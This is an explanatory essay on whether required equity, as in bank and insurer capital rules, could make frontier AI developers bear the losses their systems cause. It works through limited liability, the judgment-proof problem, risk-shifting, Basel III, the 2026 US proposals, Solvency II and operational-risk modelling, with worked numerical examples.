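# Capital and equity requirements as a way to make AI developers bear downside risk

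## Why do a company's owners not bear all the losses it can cause?

A capital requirement requires a company to fund itself with at least a set amount of its owners' money, usually in proportion to the risks it runs. Banks and insurers work under such rules, which are meant to make losses fall on owners before they reach depositors, policyholders or taxpayers, and so give owners a reason to avoid those losses. A similar rule could in principle apply to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their systems may harm people who never lent them money or bought anything from them. Owners escape part of the losses their companies cause for reasons of company law and simple arithmetic that long predate AI, and whether required equity could help with harm to these people depends on those reasons.

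### Assets, debt and limited liability

A balance sheet lists a company's position in two columns. One column shows its assets, the things it owns, such as cash, buildings and computers. The other shows where the money for them came from. Some of it is debt, which the company must repay whatever happens. The remainder is equity, the owners' claim, equal to the assets minus the debts. Here is a company with assets of $30bn that has borrowed $20bn and pledged its assets as security:

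| Assets | | Funding | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and buildings | $25bn | Debt (secured loans) | $20bn |
| Cash | $5bn | Equity (the owners' claim) | $10bn |
| Total | $30bn | Total | $30bn |

If the computers lose $4bn in value, equity falls to $6bn and the company's assets still cover the full $20bn it owes its lenders. The lenders lose money only if the assets fall by more than $10bn. That $10bn is the equity cushion, the amount by which a company's assets can fall in value before its creditors or victims go unpaid.

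The owners' losses stop at the cushion because of limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, which governs many large American companies, provides that stockholders "shall not be personally liable for the payment of the corporation's debts" unless the company's charter says otherwise, though they may be liable for their own conduct. If a court orders the company in the table to pay $100bn in damages, the owners' shares become worthless, but their houses and savings are safe.

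A bank that lends to such a company knows in advance that the owners have limited liability and can ask for security or a higher interest rate, but someone injured by the company's operations has negotiated no such protection. In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Hansmann and Kraakman wrote that limited liability for such injuries was generally acknowledged to encourage excessive risk-taking, and that most writers accepted this because they thought limited liability helped companies raise capital efficiently. Hansmann and Kraakman doubted that this benefit justified the excessive risks.

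They also showed how owners can reduce what victims can collect. In an American bankruptcy, injured people are paid after secured lenders and share whatever is left with the unsecured creditors. In the table, the lenders take $20bn and the victims can collect at most $10bn. If the owners had funded the same assets with $28bn of secured loans, the victims could collect at most $2bn. Owners can also put a dangerous activity in a separate subsidiary with few assets, as Hansmann and Kraakman reported of tobacco and hazardous-waste companies, or dissolve the company and take the money out. State law commonly lets claimants pursue shareholders for only three to five years after a dissolution, and some hazards stay hidden for longer.

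### Equity is not a reserve

Equity is a source of funding, and the company has already spent it on its assets. Journalists, bankers and officials often speak of a bank "holding" capital or "setting it aside", as if equity were money in a safe. A segregated reserve is an asset, consisting of cash or safe securities set aside to pay claims. The Niskanen Center's *Capital confusion*, an excerpt from a book by the economists Anat Admati and Martin Hellwig, compares a company's equity to a homeowner's. A buyer who makes a $30,000 down payment has $30,000 of equity, all of it invested in the house, and its value changes with the price of the house.

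The confusion between capital and reserves also appears in official documents. When a committee of the US House of Representatives wrote to ask how banks' "capital reserves" compared with those before the 2007–2008 crisis, Admati (2012) had to explain the difference between the two in her testimony before she could answer.

*The Parade of the Bankers’ New Clothes Continues* (Admati and Hellwig, 2019) gives an example of how equity absorbs losses. A bank has $100bn of assets, including $15bn of cash, funded by $97bn of deposits and $3bn of equity. If it loses $4bn on its loans, it has $96bn of assets against $97bn of deposits and is insolvent despite its cash. Had it been funded by $85bn of deposits and $15bn of equity, the same loss would have left it with $11bn of equity and enough assets to repay every depositor in full.

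The same mistake is easy to make in a rule about liability for accidents. Suppose a law requires the company in the first table to keep a $10bn segregated reserve for victims. The company can comply by borrowing another $10bn against its existing assets and putting the cash in the reserve. After a disaster, the lenders take $30bn, the victims take the $10bn reserve, and the owners lose $10bn. Without the reserve, the lenders would have taken $20bn, but the victims would still have received $10bn and the owners would still have lost $10bn. If the owners put in the new $10bn themselves, they have $20bn to lose, all of which victims can collect.

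A reserve of safe securities in a segregated account keeps its value even if an accident destroys the market for everything else the company owns. Computers and software that were worth billions the day before may then sell for very little. A reserve therefore mainly affects whether victims can collect, and a regulator who also wants the owners to have more to lose has to require equity as well.

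### The judgment-proof problem

The standard account of how limited assets affect behaviour is Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Shavell calls anyone who cannot pay in full the damages they are liable for "judgment-proof". A person with $30,000 will treat an accident that brings a $100,000 judgment exactly like one that brings a $30,000 judgment, since either takes everything. His corporate example is an electric utility with assets of $100m that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

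For example, a large technology company might have $10bn that victims could collect, and its activity might have a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm. Spending $0.5bn on a precaution would reduce that chance to 0.2%. Economists compare such options by expected loss, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $1bn | $0.2bn | $0.8bn |
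| Expected loss to the owners | $0.1bn | $0.02bn | $0.08bn |

The precaution is worthwhile for society because it costs $0.5bn and avoids $0.8bn of expected harm. The owners would spend the same $0.5bn but reduce their own expected losses by only $0.08bn, so they skip it. They may fully understand the danger, but others would bear the remaining $90bn of the possible loss.

The owners would take the precaution if they had more than $62.5bn at stake. It cuts the probability of the accident by 0.8 percentage points, so it saves them, on average, 0.8 cents for every dollar they could lose. With $62.5bn at stake, that saving equals the precaution's $0.5bn cost.

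The threshold is below the full $100bn because this precaution costs little relative to how much it reduces the risk. An equally effective precaution costing $0.05bn would be worth taking even with $10bn at stake, while one costing $0.8bn would require the full $100bn to be at stake. As equity rises, a company therefore tends to take more precautions, starting with the cheapest. Shavell proved more generally that an injurer with very few assets takes no care, and that beyond some point care rises with assets.

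The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes. Under negligence, the other main rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. If a court would regard the $0.5bn precaution as sufficient care, a firm that takes it escapes liability, and the owners save 1% of their stake instead of 0.8%. The break-even point then falls to $50bn. This is why Shavell found the judgment-proof problem milder under negligence, though owners with $10bn at stake would skip the precaution under either rule.

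Precautions usually cost money, and a dollar spent on safety is a dollar that victims can no longer collect. This makes safety slightly cheaper for owners who might lose everything anyway. Shavell left this effect out of his model by treating care as effort. In the example, it lowers the threshold from $62.5bn to about $62.4bn. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that the effect matters less when harm is less likely.

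The firm chooses whether to act at all, as well as how carefully. Suppose the activity earns the owners $0.3bn before any accident. Their expected loss is $0.1bn, so they go ahead, expecting to gain $0.2bn. Society bears $1bn of expected harm for a gain of $0.3bn. Even with the precaution, the activity would cost society $0.7bn in safety spending and remaining expected harm, so it still would not be worth doing. A stake of $62.5bn would stop this venture, because the owners would then face an expected cost of $0.625bn. It would not stop a venture that earned $0.65bn, even though that is less than the $0.7bn cost to society. Only a stake equal to the full harm completely removes the distortion in the choice of whether to act.

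The firm also will not close the gap by insuring itself voluntarily. If it skips the precaution, cover for the whole $100bn would cost at least $1bn at a fair price, and $0.9bn of that premium would go towards losses its owners would not otherwise bear. In Shavell's smaller example, a person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven-tenths of the premium protecting other people.

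This weakened care is an example of moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care when someone else will pay for a loss. A familiar case is a driver who parks carelessly because the car is fully insured. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, observes that judgment-proofness is moral hazard under a different name. The victims are like an insurer who has received no premium and cannot inspect the premises. Economists call the banking version risk-shifting, in which owners pick riskier loans because depositors or taxpayers would absorb the worst outcomes.

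Very little of this applies to ordinary accidents at companies as large as the leading AI developers, since a company with tens of billions of dollars can pay for most things that go wrong. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, accepts that for firms with considerable assets the problem is mainly relevant to large catastrophes. (Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and so has a commercial interest, but the point is a common one.) Friedman gives two examples of large catastrophes: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125bn of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16tn. The $100bn in the example is smaller than either.

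How much of the loss owners bear also depends on who gets hurt. Customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or buy something else, so the company loses revenue whether or not anyone sues. People who don't buy the product can't put that pressure on the company. Trout concludes that liability is therefore more important when the victims are third parties, and that is also where a shortage of collectable assets matters most. Safety regulation and the threat of prison can also restrain a company, whatever the size of its balance sheet. The arithmetic above describes a firm restrained only by financial liability.

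### Three conditions for required equity to work

In the example, a capital requirement affects only the amount the owners have at stake. Raising that amount from $10bn to $62.5bn changes the decision only if three conditions hold.

Equity gives owners a reason to take precautions only if the law makes the firm pay for the harm it causes. If courts would hold the firm liable in only half of such accidents, the precaution saves its owners 0.4 cents per dollar at stake, and the break-even point doubles to $125bn. That is more than the firm could owe for $100bn of harm, so no amount of equity would persuade the owners to take the precaution. In this example, equity can persuade them only if the chance of being held liable is at least 62.5%. Friedman, who proposes that AI companies share liability for catastrophes, similarly concedes that his own scheme "loses its bite" if courts rarely find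 firms liable.

For owners to bear the losses, the firm must still have assets when claims arrive. Borrowing, subsidiaries and early payouts all leave less for claimants. Requiring firms to hold more assets would help, but a high requirement excludes firms indiscriminately. Shavell describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars but whose expected losses are only about $100,000. An operator able and willing to pay that $100,000 ought to be allowed to run the plant, but a rule requiring $2m of assets may exclude him. For that reason, his later paper puts the best asset requirement below the full harm a firm could cause.

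The prospect of a loss encourages precaution only if the person who decides whether to take the precaution would bear some of that loss. In the example, the owners make this decision themselves, but in a large company executives make it. An executive who holds 1% of the shares, and has no other stake in the matter, would receive 1% of the gains and losses to shareholders, and so should make the same choice as the other shareholders would. An executive whose bonus depends on releasing a product this year may lose the bonus by stopping to take the precaution, and will not have to pay anything if the accident happens after the bonus is paid, however much equity the shareholders have put in.

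## How does required equity make a bank's owners bear its losses?

A bank owes its depositors and lenders fixed sums by contract, so it must pay them even if nobody proves fault in court. Its owners can still leave part of a loss to others if the bank has too little equity, and that affects which loans they want it to make.

### Risk-shifting

In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling described an owner who has already borrowed and then chooses between a safe investment and a risky one. The lenders receive at most what they are owed, so the owner keeps any extra gain, but the lenders share in a large enough loss. The owner may therefore prefer the risky investment even when it is worth less in total.

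Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and two ways to invest them. Safe loans will be worth 104 at the end of the year. A gamble is equally likely to be worth 120 or 80, an average of 100, so the safe loans are better for everyone taken together. The table shows what the owners receive after the bank repays its debt, leaving out interest.

| Owners receive | Debt 96, equity 4 | Debt 80, equity 20 |
|---|---|---|
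| Safe loans | 8 | 24 |
| Gamble, if it succeeds | 24 | 40 |
| Gamble, if it fails | 0 | 0 |
| Gamble, on average | 12 | 20 |

With debt of 96, the owners prefer the gamble. If it fails, the assets are worth 80 and the creditors lose 16, which limited liability spares the owners from covering. Compared with the safe loans, the owners gain 4 on average from the gamble and the creditors lose 8. With debt of 80, the assets cover the debt even if the gamble fails, so the owners bear the whole loss and choose the safe loans.

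The owners switch from the gamble to the safe loans when equity rises above 12. With debt of D, they receive 104 − D from the safe loans and, on average, half of 120 − D from the gamble. These amounts are equal when debt is 88 and equity is 12.

The figure of 12 is specific to this gamble. If the two outcomes were 130 and 70, the owners would need equity of 22 before they preferred the safe loans, and with outcomes of 150 and 50, they would need 42. So a requirement that discourages moderate gambles can leave larger ones attractive.

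### Deposit insurance as a put option

Jensen and Meckling observed that lenders who foresee risk-shifting charge a higher interest rate or write restrictions into the loan contract. Depositors have little reason to do either, because the government insures most of them. *Testimony of Jeremy C. Kress* (2024), a statement to a US House subcommittee, describes this as moral hazard, in which creditors who expect a rescue do not monitor the bank. Kress is a law professor who once worked on capital rules at the Federal Reserve.

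The economist Robert Merton showed in 1977 how to price deposit insurance by treating it as a put option, which gives its holder the right to sell something at a fixed price. Someone with the right to sell a share for 96 gains 16 if the share falls to 80, and nothing if it stays above 96. Deposit insurance pays out in the same way. If a bank with insured debts of 96 ends the year with assets of 80, the insurer covers the missing 16. It is as if the owners could sell the bank's assets to the insurer for 96 and repay the depositors.

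In general, the insurer pays whichever is larger, zero or the debt minus the assets. The owners' expected return is then the average value of the assets, minus the debt, plus the average insurance payment. For the bank with debt of 96, that gives:

- safe loans: 104 − 96 + 0 = 8
- gamble: 100 − 96 + 8 = 12

The gamble destroys 4 of value but draws 8 from the insurer. The insurance is worth 4 at a debt of 88, which exactly offsets the loss, and nothing at a debt of 80.

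Merton used the standard formula for pricing options to value the guarantee when assets can take any value. Under this formula, a one-year guarantee for a bank with assets of 100 and insured debts of 96 in present value is worth about 0.6 if the assets' annual return has a standard deviation of 5%. It is worth about 2.2 if the standard deviation is 10%, so doubling the risk roughly quadruples the subsidy. With debts of 80, the guarantee is worth only about 0.04, even at the higher risk.

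An insurer could try to recover the subsidy by charging riskier banks higher premiums, as the American deposit insurer does, but it has to detect the risk first, and a bank can change its investments after paying. Equity lowers the value of the option whatever investments the bank later chooses. According to Kress, the failures of Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic Bank and Signature Bank in 2023 cost the insurance fund an estimated $34.1bn, and the insurer had to recover nearly half of it through special fees on the surviving banks.

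### The Basel III rules

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international body of central banks and regulators, agreed on the Basel III rules after the 2007–2008 financial crisis. These are minimum standards, which each country writes into its own law.

The calculation starts by multiplying each asset by a risk weight, a factor that reflects its estimated risk. Here is a bank with $100bn of assets and typical weights:

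| Asset | Amount | Risk weight | Risk-weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | $20bn | 0% | $0bn |
| Mortgages | $40bn | 50% | $20bn |
| Business loans | $40bn | 100% | $40bn |
| Total | $100bn | | $60bn |

A full calculation adds amounts for trading losses and for operational risk, which covers events such as fraud and lawsuits.

The bank must then have common equity of at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets, or $2.7bn. Common equity, which regulators call common equity tier 1 (CET1), consists mainly of ordinary shares and retained profits. Tier 1 capital, which also includes some preferred shares, must be at least 6% of risk-weighted assets. Total capital, which can also include certain long-term debts that rank behind deposits, must be at least 8%, so "capital" in bank regulation is slightly broader than equity.

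Banks must also hold a conservation buffer of 2.5% in common equity above the minimum, which raises the example bank's requirement to 7%, or $4.2bn. A bank may let its equity fall into the buffer, but the rules then limit its dividends, share buybacks and bonuses, more tightly the further its equity falls. Báo Mới's *Mỹ dự kiến hoàn thiện quy định về vốn Basel III* (2026) reports that Vietnam has adopted these minimums and is phasing in the buffer over four years. Regulators may add a further buffer of up to 2.5% during a credit boom.

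Large American banks have a buffer of at least 2.5%, based on a stress test in which the Federal Reserve estimates how much capital each bank would lose in a severe recession. The Federal Reserve voted 6–1 in September 2026 to average the results over two years (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Báo Mới reports that the change should roughly halve the year-to-year swings in the requirement.

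The largest banks must also hold extra equity, called a surcharge. International regulators publish an annual list of banks whose failure would endanger the financial system. The 2026 list has 29 banks, and JPMorgan is the only one with a surcharge of 2.5% (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*). The Federal Reserve sets the actual surcharge for American banks. A surcharge of 2.5% would raise the required equity in the example to 9.5%, or $5.7bn. Of all the Basel rules, this surcharge comes closest to a charge for harm to outsiders, because it depends on how much damage a bank's failure would do to others.

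Finally, the leverage ratio compares tier 1 capital with the bank's total exposure, without risk weights. The exposure includes some commitments that do not appear on the balance sheet, such as promises to lend. The international minimum is 3%, or $3bn for the example bank if it has no such commitments. The bank already needs more than that under the risk-weighted rules, so the leverage ratio does not increase the capital it needs.

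Even $5.7bn is only 5.7% of the bank's assets, less than half the cushion that made the gamble unattractive in the earlier example. The comparison is rough, because no supervisor would let a bank stake everything on one coin toss, but real banks have lost more than 5.7% of their assets. *Regulators’ Bank Capital Proposals Don’t Go Far Enough To Improve Financial Stability* (Center for American Progress, 2024) puts the losses at 13% of assets at Washington Mutual in 2008, and at least 17% at Silicon Valley Bank and 11% at Signature Bank in 2023. The Center is a think tank that wants higher requirements, and it based the 2023 figures on the deposit insurer's early estimates of its own costs.

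### Why a leverage ratio backs up risk weights

Risk weights are estimates, and some will be too low. Suppose a bank puts all of its $100bn into securities with a risk weight of 20%. Its risk-weighted assets are $20bn, so a requirement of 7% amounts to $1.4bn of equity. If the securities lose 2% of their value, or $2bn, the bank is insolvent. A leverage ratio of 3% would have required $3bn, and the bank would have survived with $1bn of equity left.

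Owners who want to shift risk will look for these assets, because a low risk weight lets them fund a gamble almost entirely with debt. *Courting Crisis*, a 2026 commentary by Kress and the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kermit Schoenholtz, describes risk-based requirements as more precise than the leverage ratio but easier to exploit.

A leverage ratio alone would create the opposite problem. A bank would need the same equity for $1bn of government bonds as for $1bn of risky loans, and the loans pay more interest. So when the leverage ratio is the stricter of the two rules, it discourages banks from owning safe assets.

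The United States relaxed its leverage ratio partly for this reason. Rules adopted after the crisis had set a minimum of 5% for the largest American banks. A rule completed in December 2025 lowered each bank's minimum to 3% plus half of its surcharge under the international method. Kress and his co-authors put the new minimum at 3.9% on average. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in October 2026 that banks were using the extra room to buy more government bonds (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function*). Regulators wanted this effect, but it doesn't answer the objection that the leverage ratio is now a weaker backstop if the risk weights are wrong.

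### What supervisors do as equity erodes

A bank that starts with plenty of equity may lose it. Suppose the bank with debt of 80 and equity of 20 loses 16 on old loans, leaving it with assets of 84 and equity of 4. If it can invest the 84 on the same terms as before, its owners expect about 7.4 from safe loans and 10.4 from the gamble, so they prefer the gamble. Bankers and economists call this gambling for resurrection.

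For this reason American law does not leave a weakening bank to its owners until the equity is gone. A system known as prompt corrective action, which Congress created in 1991, requires regulators to intervene in stages:

| Stage | Main triggers | Consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Undercapitalised | Common equity below 4.5% of risk-weighted assets, or tier 1 capital below 4% of total assets | The bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and must limit its growth |
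| Significantly undercapitalised | Either ratio below 3% | Regulators must take stronger steps, such as ordering a sale of shares, restricting risky activities or replacing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% of total assets or less | Regulators must normally take over the bank within 90 days |

Taking over a bank while it still has some equity is meant to prevent a last gamble and to leave enough assets for depositors. The timing depends on how quickly the accounts show losses. Banks may record bonds at their original cost if they intend to hold them until repayment, and falls in the market value of those bonds do not reduce regulatory capital. Kress and his co-authors describe how Silicon Valley Bank moved billions of dollars of securities into this category and kept reporting strong capital ratios while rising interest rates cut the value of its assets. The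 bank collapsed when depositors noticed. Because capital ratios trigger the staged powers, those powers were little use against a loss that barely appeared in the ratios.

### Is equity expensive?

Banks often object that equity costs more than debt, because shareholders expect a higher return than depositors do. Admati and Hellwig reply with a theorem that the economists Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller published in 1958.

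Suppose a bank's assets return 5% a year on average and its debt costs 4%. If it funds $100 of assets with $90 of debt and $10 of equity, it pays $3.60 in interest and has $1.40 left for shareholders, a return of 14% on their $10. If it doubles its equity to $20 and cuts its debt to $80, interest falls to $3.20, leaving $1.80 for shareholders, a return of 9%.

The extra equity reduces the shareholders' risk, because a 5% fall in the bank's assets now wipes out a quarter of their investment instead of half. Modigliani and Miller proved that, without taxes, bankruptcy costs or subsidies, the return shareholders demand falls by just enough to leave the total cost of funding unchanged. A banker who overlooks this and assumes that shareholders will still insist on 14% concludes that the bank must earn $6 on its assets instead of $5, and so must charge borrowers a percentage point more.

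Real banks do have taxes and subsidies. American companies can deduct interest from their taxable profits. The $10 of extra equity saves the bank $0.40 of interest, so at the federal tax rate of 21% it pays about eight cents more tax per $100 of assets. This cost to the bank is revenue for the government. Admati and Hellwig, writing with Peter DeMarzo and Paul Pfleiderer, therefore distinguish the private cost of equity from its cost to society. Kress agrees and describes the tax deduction and public guarantees as, in effect, subsidies to shareholders for using debt.

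The bank with the gamble shows how much the two costs can differ. With equity of 4, its owners gamble and expect to receive 12, a gain of 8, while the insurer expects to lose 8. If a regulator makes them put in 20, they choose the safe loans and receive 24, a gain of 4, and the insurer loses nothing. The requirement costs the owners 4 and saves the insurer 8. Equity is expensive for the owners, but much of that expense is a subsidy they no longer receive. The same would be true of any company whose accident victims bear the losses that the insurer bears here.

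Banks and some regulators reply that higher requirements reduce lending, whatever the theory implies. For example, a bank with $6bn of equity and $100bn of risk-weighted assets can reach a required ratio of 10% by raising another $4bn of equity or by cutting its risk-weighted assets to $60bn. Owners who dislike sharing gains with creditors may choose to cut assets. A regulator can limit this by requiring a dollar amount of new equity, or by stopping dividends until the bank has built up that equity.

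When American regulators proposed raising capital requirements in 2023, they accepted that lending might fall slightly but expected the benefits of a safer system to outweigh the cost. The Center for American Progress cites research that found virtually no effect on the overall funding costs of banks with at least $200bn of assets, though smaller banks faced some extra cost.

Equity may also support lending in a crisis. Kress quotes a Basel Committee review that compared countries whose banks entered a crisis with different capital ratios. One extra percentage point of capital was associated with annual loan growth 0.29 percentage points higher over the next five years. He adds that bankers warned of severe damage when requirements rose after 2008, but the longest economic expansion in American history followed. These observations make it hard to believe that moderate increases in equity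 have a large lasting cost, though neither proves that equity caused the lending. Banks with more equity may be better run, and very low interest rates also helped the expansion.

### The American proposals of March 2026

On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, proposed to lower capital requirements. Their 2023 plan would have raised common-equity requirements by 16% across large banks and by 19% for the very largest, according to Center for American Progress. Kress and his co-authors report the regulators' estimates for the new plan:

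| Banks | Estimated change in required capital |
|---|---|
| Largest banks | −4.8% |
| Large regional banks | −5.2% |
| Banks with less than $100bn of assets | −7.8% |

The cut amounts to nearly $88bn of common equity for the largest banks. The system-wide ratio of common equity to risk-weighted assets would fall from 13.4% to about 12.9%.

The plan has three parts. The largest banks now calculate their risk-weighted assets twice, once with their own models and once with a standard method, and must meet whichever requirement is higher. The first part would replace this with a single calculation for banks with at least $700bn of assets, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). The second would revise the risk weights for most other banks and make some large banks count unrealised gains and losses on certain securities.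 The third would reduce the surcharge on the eight largest American banks, a change that accounts for $33bn of the $88bn.

Regulators want to change the capital rules mainly because the present ones match risk poorly and duplicate one another. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) adds that capital would remain substantially higher than before the financial crisis. Regulators also want to bring lending back to banks, whose share of new mortgages fell from about 60% in 2008 to 35% in 2023, according to American Banker's *Fed's Bowman says Basel proposal still on track for end of Q1*. The Fed's Bowman would rather have such lending inside banks, where supervisors can watch it.

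Kress and his co-authors answer that banks gained market share between 2011 and 2016, while capital requirements were rising. They add that the financial system may become safer if lending does move to companies with less debt than banks. The fall in mortgage lending fits the regulators' account, but comparing 2008 with 2023 cannot separate the effect of capital rules from the effects of other changes in the mortgage market.

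More broadly, the critics complain that the regulators assumed banks would leave their balance sheets unchanged. Kress and his co-authors expect banks to pay the freed equity out to shareholders and move into assets with low risk weights. They point out that the largest banks bought back a record $33bn of their own shares in the first quarter of 2026. Most of that quarter came before the March proposals, so the purchases can reflect only earlier changes or an expectation of looser rules. The critics also cite estimates of the best capital ratio as high as 31%, whereas the regulators place 12.9% within an "optimal range".

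They also object to the single calculation, because comparing two results guards against errors and manipulation. This objection is stronger for trading losses, where banks would still use their own models, than for loans, where the new calculation uses standard methods and a bank cannot lower the results by adjusting its models. Basel III limits how far a bank's own models can lower its requirement below the standard result. The proposal would let a bank use the standard result whenever its own model gave a higher one. It would also lower requirements for some trading risks that have too little price data to model reliably, whereas Basel III raises them.

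Another disagreement is whether to judge the changes separately or together. Bowman described a "bottom-up" review that assesses each rule on its own merits and sets no target for total capital, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Vice Chair for Supervision Outlines Proposals to Recalibrate Bank Capital Framework*. Kress and his co-authors want regulators to assess the changes to the leverage ratio, the stress tests and the risk-based rules together. Their argument is persuasive here because the regulators had defended the lower leverage ratio by saying that risk-based requirements would remain the tighter limit, and then proposed to lower those as well.

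Banks broadly support the plan but want further changes. It would require capital against 10% of undrawn credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as unused credit-card limits, which need no capital today. For $100bn of unused limits with a risk weight of 100%, a 7% requirement would amount to $0.7bn of equity. Banks say this would force them to offer less credit, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The regulators reply that banks may not cancel the lines when markets are under stress.

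The rules were still not final on 1 December 2026, when Bowman told Congress that she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on them by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Bowman*). The advocacy group Better Markets has sued, accusing Bowman of secretly meeting bank executives to shape the proposals. The Federal Reserve asked the court to dismiss the case as premature because the rules were still pending (Perera 2026, *Fed Says Better Markets' Capital Rule Bias Suit Is Premature*). Portfolio reports that bank executives and lawyers no longer expect major changes to the final text.

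## How do capital rules handle losses that are rare and hard to estimate?

A bank can estimate mortgage losses from the records of millions of past borrowers, but it has no such record for a lawsuit large enough to ruin it, and nobody has one for a disaster caused by an AI system. Insurance and bank supervisors still set capital requirements for rare losses, and their methods are the closest precedents in financial regulation for AI harm.

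### The 1-in-200 standard

Solvency II, the European Union's capital rules for insurers, took effect in 2016. It requires an insurer to have enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of outcomes over the next year. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, the European insurance regulator's copy of the rule, expresses this as a Value-at-Risk at a 99.5% confidence level, which is the loss that the insurer has a 99.5% chance of not exceeding. For existing business, the requirement covers only unexpected losses, because insurers must separately have assets to match the claims they expect to pay.

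Value-at-Risk does not measure how bad the worst 0.5% of outcomes are. Take the technology company whose activity had a 1% chance of causing $100bn of harm, or 0.2% with a precaution. Suppose it had to meet the 99.5% standard for this harm alone, and courts would make it pay in full. The table compares its requirement under Value-at-Risk with its requirement under expected shortfall, the average loss across the worst 0.5% of outcomes.

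| Chance of $100bn of harm | Value-at-Risk | Expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100bn | $100bn |
| 0.6% | $100bn | $100bn |
| 0.4% | $0 | $80bn |
| 0.2% | $0 | $40bn |

Under Value-at-Risk, the requirement disappears once the chance of disaster falls below 0.5%, so the company has a strong reason to bring its estimate just under that line and no reason to reduce the risk further. Under expected shortfall, the requirement keeps falling gradually as the chance drops below 0.5%. American regulators proposed in March 2026 to use expected shortfall for banks' trading losses, according to National Mortgage News' *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. Both measures still require knowing whether the chance is 0.4% or 0.6%.

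### Combining separate risks

An insurer using the standard Solvency II formula calculates a separate requirement for each type of risk, always to the 99.5% standard. Adding these requirements together would treat everything as going wrong in the same year, so the formula combines them using correlations, where 0 means two risks are unrelated and 1 means they always move together. It multiplies the requirements for every pair of risks by each other and by their correlation, adds up the results, and takes the square root.

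For example, an insurer needs €30m for market risk (falls in its investments), €40m for non-life risk (property, motor and liability claims) and €10m for default risk (reinsurers and others failing to pay what they owe). The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009) sets the correlation between default and non-life risk at 0.5, and the other two correlations at 0.25:

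- each risk by itself: 30² + 40² + 10² = 2,600
- market and non-life: 2 × 0.25 × 30 × 40 = 600
- market and default: 2 × 0.25 × 30 × 10 = 150
- non-life and default: 2 × 0.5 × 40 × 10 = 400

The total is 3,750, and its square root gives a requirement of about €61m, compared with €80m from simple addition. The requirement is nearly a quarter lower because the formula assumes that the insurer's different losses will rarely coincide. If a crisis doubled every correlation, the same calculation would give €70m.

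The insurer then adds an amount for operational risk, which EIOPA defines to include legal risks but not strategic decisions or damage to reputation. For most business, the rules cap this amount at 30% of the total for the other risks, or about €18m here. An insurer can use its own model instead of the standard formula if its supervisor approves.

### American risk-based capital

Before the 1990s, each American state required the same fixed minimum capital from every insurer, whatever its size or risks. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators set common standards, describes in *Risk-Based Capital* how this changed after a wave of failures. Congress's auditors counted 176 insolvencies of life and health insurers between 1975 and 1990, four-fifths of them after 1982.

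The replacement is a set of formulas that multiply items in an insurer's accounts, such as its bonds or premiums, by fixed factors. The formulas too allow for the chance that losses will not coincide, mostly by treating the main categories of risk as unrelated. Charges of $30m for assets and $40m for underwriting would combine to $50m, the square root of 30² + 40². Adding 3% for operational risk brings the total to $51.5m.

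Half of that total, about $26m, is the authorised control level, at which a regulator may take over the insurer. If the insurer's capital is at least three times this level, the regulator takes no action. Between two and three times the level, the regulator checks for deteriorating results. Below twice the level, about $52m, the insurer must submit a recovery plan. Below 70% of the level, about $18m, the regulator must take control.

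The American system for insurers is mainly a warning system. NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Preamble* describes the system's results as thresholds for intervention and rejects their use as targets or rankings. Unlike the European standard, the American system does not set capital to match a single probability of survival for the whole company. However, its formula for property insurers includes a charge for hurricanes and earthquakes based on modelled 1-in-100-year losses.

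Both systems concentrate on risks that can be measured. Solvency II covers "quantifiable" risks, and the NAIC's principles refer to "measurable" ones. The NAIC wants its formulas to include emerging risks by the time they become material to insurers, and accepts that this will sometimes mean relying heavily on expert judgement and proxies. A harm that nobody can measure attracts no capital charge until a supervisor is willing to rely on such judgement and proxies.

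### Banks' models of operational risk

Operational losses, such as those from fraud, system failures and lawsuits, are the bank losses most similar to AI harm, because they arise from how a company runs its business and have little to do with what it owns. The Basel Committee first required capital for them in 2004. Under its most sophisticated option, the advanced measurement approach, each bank modelled its own losses and needed enough capital to cover a 1-in-1,000-year outcome.

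A bank typically estimated how often losses occurred and how their sizes varied, simulated a very large number of years, and took the total annual loss that was exceeded in only 0.1% of those years. The rules called for at least five years of the bank's own loss data, supplemented by other banks' losses and by imagined scenarios.

Suppose a bank has on average one loss above $10m each year, and each doubling in size makes a loss 2.8 times as rare. Its 1-in-1,000-year loss is then about $1bn. If each doubling makes a loss only 2.3 times as rare, the figure is $3.2bn, and if it makes a loss twice as rare, $10bn. Five years of data would contain about five losses above $10m, far too few to tell these cases apart. So the bank could defend a requirement of $1bn or one several times higher with the same evidence, and its owners would have a reason to prefer the lower one.

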